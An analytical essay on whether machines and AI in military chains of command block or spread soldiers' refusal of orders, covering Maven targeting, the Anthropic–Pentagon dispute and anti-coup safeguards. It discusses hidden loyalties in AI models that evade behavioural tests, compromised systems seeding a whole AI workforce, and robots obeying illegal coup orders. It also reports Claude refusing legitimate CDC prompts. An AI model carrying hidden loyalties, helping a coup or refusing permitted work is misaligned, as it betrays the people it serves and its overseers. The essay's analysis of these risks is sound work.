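Neither experiment asked anyone to obey an order, hurt someone or risk arrest. The costliest decision was how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. Participants also talked to the AI without their friends, and an argument that persuades someone alone at a screen may fail when a trusted comrade gives the opposite advice.

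A talking machine is still only one source, unless soldiers mistake several of its accounts for different comrades. Speech can also work against the ruler, because a soldier can ask the machine whether an order is lawful. If it answers honestly, every soldier who asks could get the same reason to refuse.

### A machine that threatens or reports

A machine that is armed or reports refusals can put pressure on soldiers even if they don't see it as a comrade. Vollmer and colleagues point out that robots usually belong to someone and may exert pressure as proxies for their owners. A soldier who is indifferent to the robot itself may still worry a great deal that an officer is watching through its camera.

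No published study appears to have measured whether such machines would make soldiers more or less willing to refuse. The history of human guards gives reasons to expect either effect. In Syria, many soldiers kept obeying while officers and intelligence agents stood behind them. In Kiel, arrests and the secret removal of weapons gave sailors new reasons to revolt.

The effect of a physical threat depends on how many people it can reach. If the machines guarding a unit can seize two people, a soldier who will accept a one-in-four risk of arrest will refuse orders only if at least seven others do too. If the machines can seize four people, she needs 15 others. More machines raise her threshold, but a large enough group still lowers her risk to a level she will accept.

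A machine that records refusals takes away some of the safety of refusing in a large group, because it can identify 80 people as easily as two. But a regime that has just lost control of 80 soldiers may not be able to punish them. So recording probably deters the first few refusers more than those who join later and expect the regime to fall.

Surveillance could also expose soldiers who pretend to obey, such as the Syrians who aimed to miss. If a machine could detect deliberate misses, some of these soldiers would aim at the crowd. Others might refuse openly, and their comrades would see them do it.

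Resentment of a machine can set off a mass refusal even if only one soldier feels it. Suppose each of ten soldiers will refuse orders only once a certain number of the others have, and these thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Nobody will go first, so nobody refuses. Then a machine arrives to watch them, and one of the two soldiers with a threshold of 1 is so angry that she refuses alone. The other follows her, and then the rest do. But if the machine also frightens the other soldier enough to raise his threshold to 2, she remains the only one who refuses. A ruler who knew only that machines frighten most soldiers could not tell which would happen.

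Machines could make a threat more credible than human guards can. The sailors on the Thüringen could hope that the torpedo-boat crews would not fire on them, but soldiers facing a machine that always obeys would have no such hope. However, they might be more willing to destroy the machine than to fire on other soldiers.

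## Machines in the chain of command and the people behind them

An automated unit needs people to supervise it, repair it, write its software and sell it to the government. Soldiers who resent the machine can smash it, but the people who keep it running can stop it from their desks. A ruler who uses machines as a firebreak therefore removes some people from his force and comes to depend on others, who vary with the machine's job.

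### Three jobs for a machine

| Job | Human ties that disappear | Ties that remain | New ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed or patrolling unit between two human units | Friendships between the soldiers it replaced and those on either side | Direct ties between the two human units | Operators and repair crews who deal with both sides |
| Relay that carries messages | Signals staff who knew each other and read what they passed on | Every conversation the relay lets through, and private phones | Network administrators and the company that runs the equipment |
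| Staff software that drafts and passes on orders | Staff officers who compared notes with colleagues elsewhere | Commanders who approve the orders and troops who carry them out | Suppliers, their engineers and the people who prepare the data |

An armed machine that replaces soldiers comes closest to a blocked node, but it has no effect on personal ties that bypass it. A soldier on one side of the machine can still phone a cousin on the other.

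An automated relay that passes on every message does little to stop defection from spreading. It would not have added its own news to the navy's official traffic, as the telegraphists did in 1946. But two officers who want to discuss an order can do so as easily over an automatic exchange as through a human operator, who might listen in. To act as a firebreak, a relay has to filter messages or cut calls, and soldiers may notice when their calls keep failing.

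Staff officers often learn about an order before the troops do. They can delay it, ask a lawyer about it or warn a friend in another headquarters, and none of this looks much like mutiny. Software that drafts and sends the order removes those chances, but carrying it out still depends on the soldiers who receive it choosing to obey.

Machines have relayed messages for decades. Automatic exchanges replaced most human telephone operators during the twentieth century, and Ukraine's army now relies heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Armed machines are less common. Both sides in Ukraine use ground robots, mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Some carry machine guns, but people steer most of them remotely.

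Police mostly use machines to watch. Many American departments send camera drones to emergency calls. Patrol robots have had less success. New York's police tried one in the Times Square subway station in 2023, with an officer beside it, and withdrew it early the next year. There is no public record of a government posting armed robots among its own units to keep them obedient.

### Maven: fewer staff and less time

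The best-documented staff software is the US military's Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find possible targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and the Pentagon gave it long-term status in March 2026.

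In the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this was ten times as many as was possible before Maven.

Targeting with Maven also takes far fewer people. Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises to match the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a campaign group, gives the figures as 20 soldiers, compared with 2,000 in a targeting cell during the 2003 Iraq war. This compares an exercise with a real war, so the true saving may be smaller.

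Suppose each member of a targeting staff has a 1 in 500 chance of objecting to an order strongly enough to leak it. The chance that at least one person does so is 98% in a staff of 2,000 and about 4% in a staff of 20. However, each member of the smaller staff is much harder to do without, because five people stopping work would remove a quarter of it but would barely affect the work of the larger one.

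People still decide what to strike, but they have little time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention, although planners had probably prepared many targets in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor (2026) interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, called the time operators have to review the intelligence "exceedingly small".

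On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up the error if it merely copies existing practice.

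Nothing suggests that Maven's users wanted to refuse orders, and bombing another country is very different from firing on one's own people. But similar conditions could make it harder to refuse orders at home. An officer who has a few minutes for each decision and little information beyond a summary on a screen may approve an order she would have refused if she had known what it involved.

### The people who keep machines working

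Some of the people behind a machine are easy to replace. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, a U.S. Army news page, describes plans for an eight-hour, hands-on course for Maven operators. A commander whose operators walked out might be able to train replacements by the next day. It would take much longer to replace the engineers who know where the system gets its data and how to repair it.

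A government can pay a dozen engineers well, watch them closely and choose them for their loyalty, which is much harder with thousands of soldiers. But if the engineers refuse to work, the government may lose every machine they maintain. Suppose 12 engineers maintain machines that replaced 200 soldiers. If the machines need maintenance every two days and nobody else can do it, a refusal by all 12 would soon have the same effect as a refusal by all 200 soldiers. The engineers probably know each other well, so a refusal that began among them could spread fast.

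Repair crews can restore the connection between units that the machines were supposed to break. In the earlier example of two barracks, replacing two of A's three liaisons with machines meant that each liaison in B saw only one refusal, when she needed to see two before refusing herself. If a technician who services machines in both barracks and has got to know the soldiers there sees people in A refuse and joins them, B's liaisons will have seen two refusals. They then refuse as well, and the rest of B follows.

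A supplier's power depends partly on whether it sells a product or runs a service. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in Crimea, for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. The service ran on his company's equipment, so Ukraine could not use it there without him. A company that has handed over a finished copy of its software may have no such control. A central question in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became whether the company had such control.

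### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records him saying that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

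A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to support this. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivering it, or see what military users type. Its contract banned certain uses, but it had no technical means of enforcing the ban. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

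A month later, a federal appeals court reached a different result under another law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. They reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

Anthropic told the judges that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as answering that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

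The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. It read the law as depending on what the company did, not why. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, criticises this reading in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It also describes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who work by deception. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

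The two rulings disagree more about what the law allows than about what Anthropic could do. The company could not stop Claude during an operation, but it could influence how the next version behaved. A ruler who needs obedience for one night has little to fear from such a supplier, provided his machines already work. If he wants them to stay useful for years, he needs either the supplier's cooperation or someone who can replace it.

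Replacing a supplier takes time. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Maven reportedly ran Claude when the war began. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

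Anthropic's refusal did not spread to its main rival, OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. Companies may have thresholds for refusing, much as soldiers do, and the designation has probably raised them. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment.

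### Faults that machines share

Human units that share a grievance still tend to refuse orders at different times, and some never do. Machines running the same software can all fail at once, because a bad update or security flaw affects every copy. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took Starlink offline around the world for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that the service was down along the entire front.

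An attacker who finds a flaw could also take over many machines at once. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems, so a hidden loyalty in one could end up in all of them.

Suppose ten machines each have about a 5% chance of failing during a crisis. The average number of failures is 0.5, whatever the cause. But the chance of losing all ten at once depends almost entirely on whether they share a fault.

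| Cause of failure | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults, 5% for each machine | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| One fault that all ten share, 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Separate faults of 4% each, plus a shared fault of 1% | 34% | 1% |

Shared software can lower or raise a ruler's risk, depending on where the machines are placed. Suppose each of ten machines has a 5% chance of failing. If they block ten separate links between two halves of a force, refusal can spread through any one gap, so the risk is 40% with separate faults and 5% with a shared one. If they block the ten links along a single row of barracks, refusal that begins at one end has to pass all ten machines to reach the other, so a shared fault raises the risk from almost nothing to 5%.

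When machines fail separately, engineers can also learn from one failure before the other machines break down. If the machines share a fault, engineers may not discover it until all of them stop, possibly during an uprising.

### Safeguards and objections

Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law. In its example of how this could go wrong, a military trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup. A useful rule would have to say in advance which takes priority.

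A machine that refuses illegal orders is no longer a blocked node, but it can help a cascade spread only if soldiers take its refusal into account. Suppose the two machines among A's liaisons refuse along with everyone else in A. If B's liaisons count the machines, each sees three refusals, as she would have before the machines arrived. This restores the old bridge, and all of B refuses. If they ignore the machines, each sees only one refusal and B keeps obeying.

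If all of an army's robots ran the same software, a thousand refusals of the same order would reflect a single judgment. News that every robot had refused would be hard to ignore, but a soldier who understood this might give the refusals no more weight than one.

Commanders have good reason to object to machines that can all refuse at once. A mistaken refusal could paralyse an army during a war, and an enemy might trigger one by forging evidence that an order was illegal. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

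One answer is to let machines refuse only a few kinds of order, such as firing on unarmed civilians at home, and to have them stop and refer the decision to a human. A machine that can only stop cannot change sides or attack its commanders, but stopping, as shirking soldiers do, may be enough to save a crowd.

Requiring machines to follow the law is a weak safeguard against a ruler who can change it. The law may also have gaps. During its negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A human soldier may refuse a lawful order because it is cruel, but a machine that followed only the law would carry it out.

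Audits for hidden loyalties would examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Testing behaviour alone could easily miss a hidden loyalty. If one prompt in a million triggers it, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. Audits would be less useful against a firebreak, because its machines may obey the head of state openly, with no hidden loyalty to find.

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. If three firms' products each have an independent 5% chance of a disabling fault, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000, although the chance that at least one fails is 14%. The benefit shrinks if the firms build on the same underlying model or use the same data centres. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to drop one that refuses, as Hegseth's remark to Anthropic suggests.

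Requiring people to authorise a machine's use of force restores the chance that someone in the chain of command will refuse. Forethought proposes that no one person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. But a limit on numbers might not prevent a firebreak, which may need only a few machines.

Who gives the authorisation matters more. Suppose three people must all approve an order, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one refuses. If they always act together, perhaps because the ruler chose all three from his own family, the chance is only 20%. Relatives may also be less likely to refuse. Whoever the approvers are, they need enough time and information to understand what they are approving.

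Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but argues that one person cannot remove others, such as terms of service that developers enforce technically. Anthropic could not enforce its terms with the Pentagon technically. It does build other limits into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit majority counted those as evidence that the Pentagon was entitled to exclude the company.
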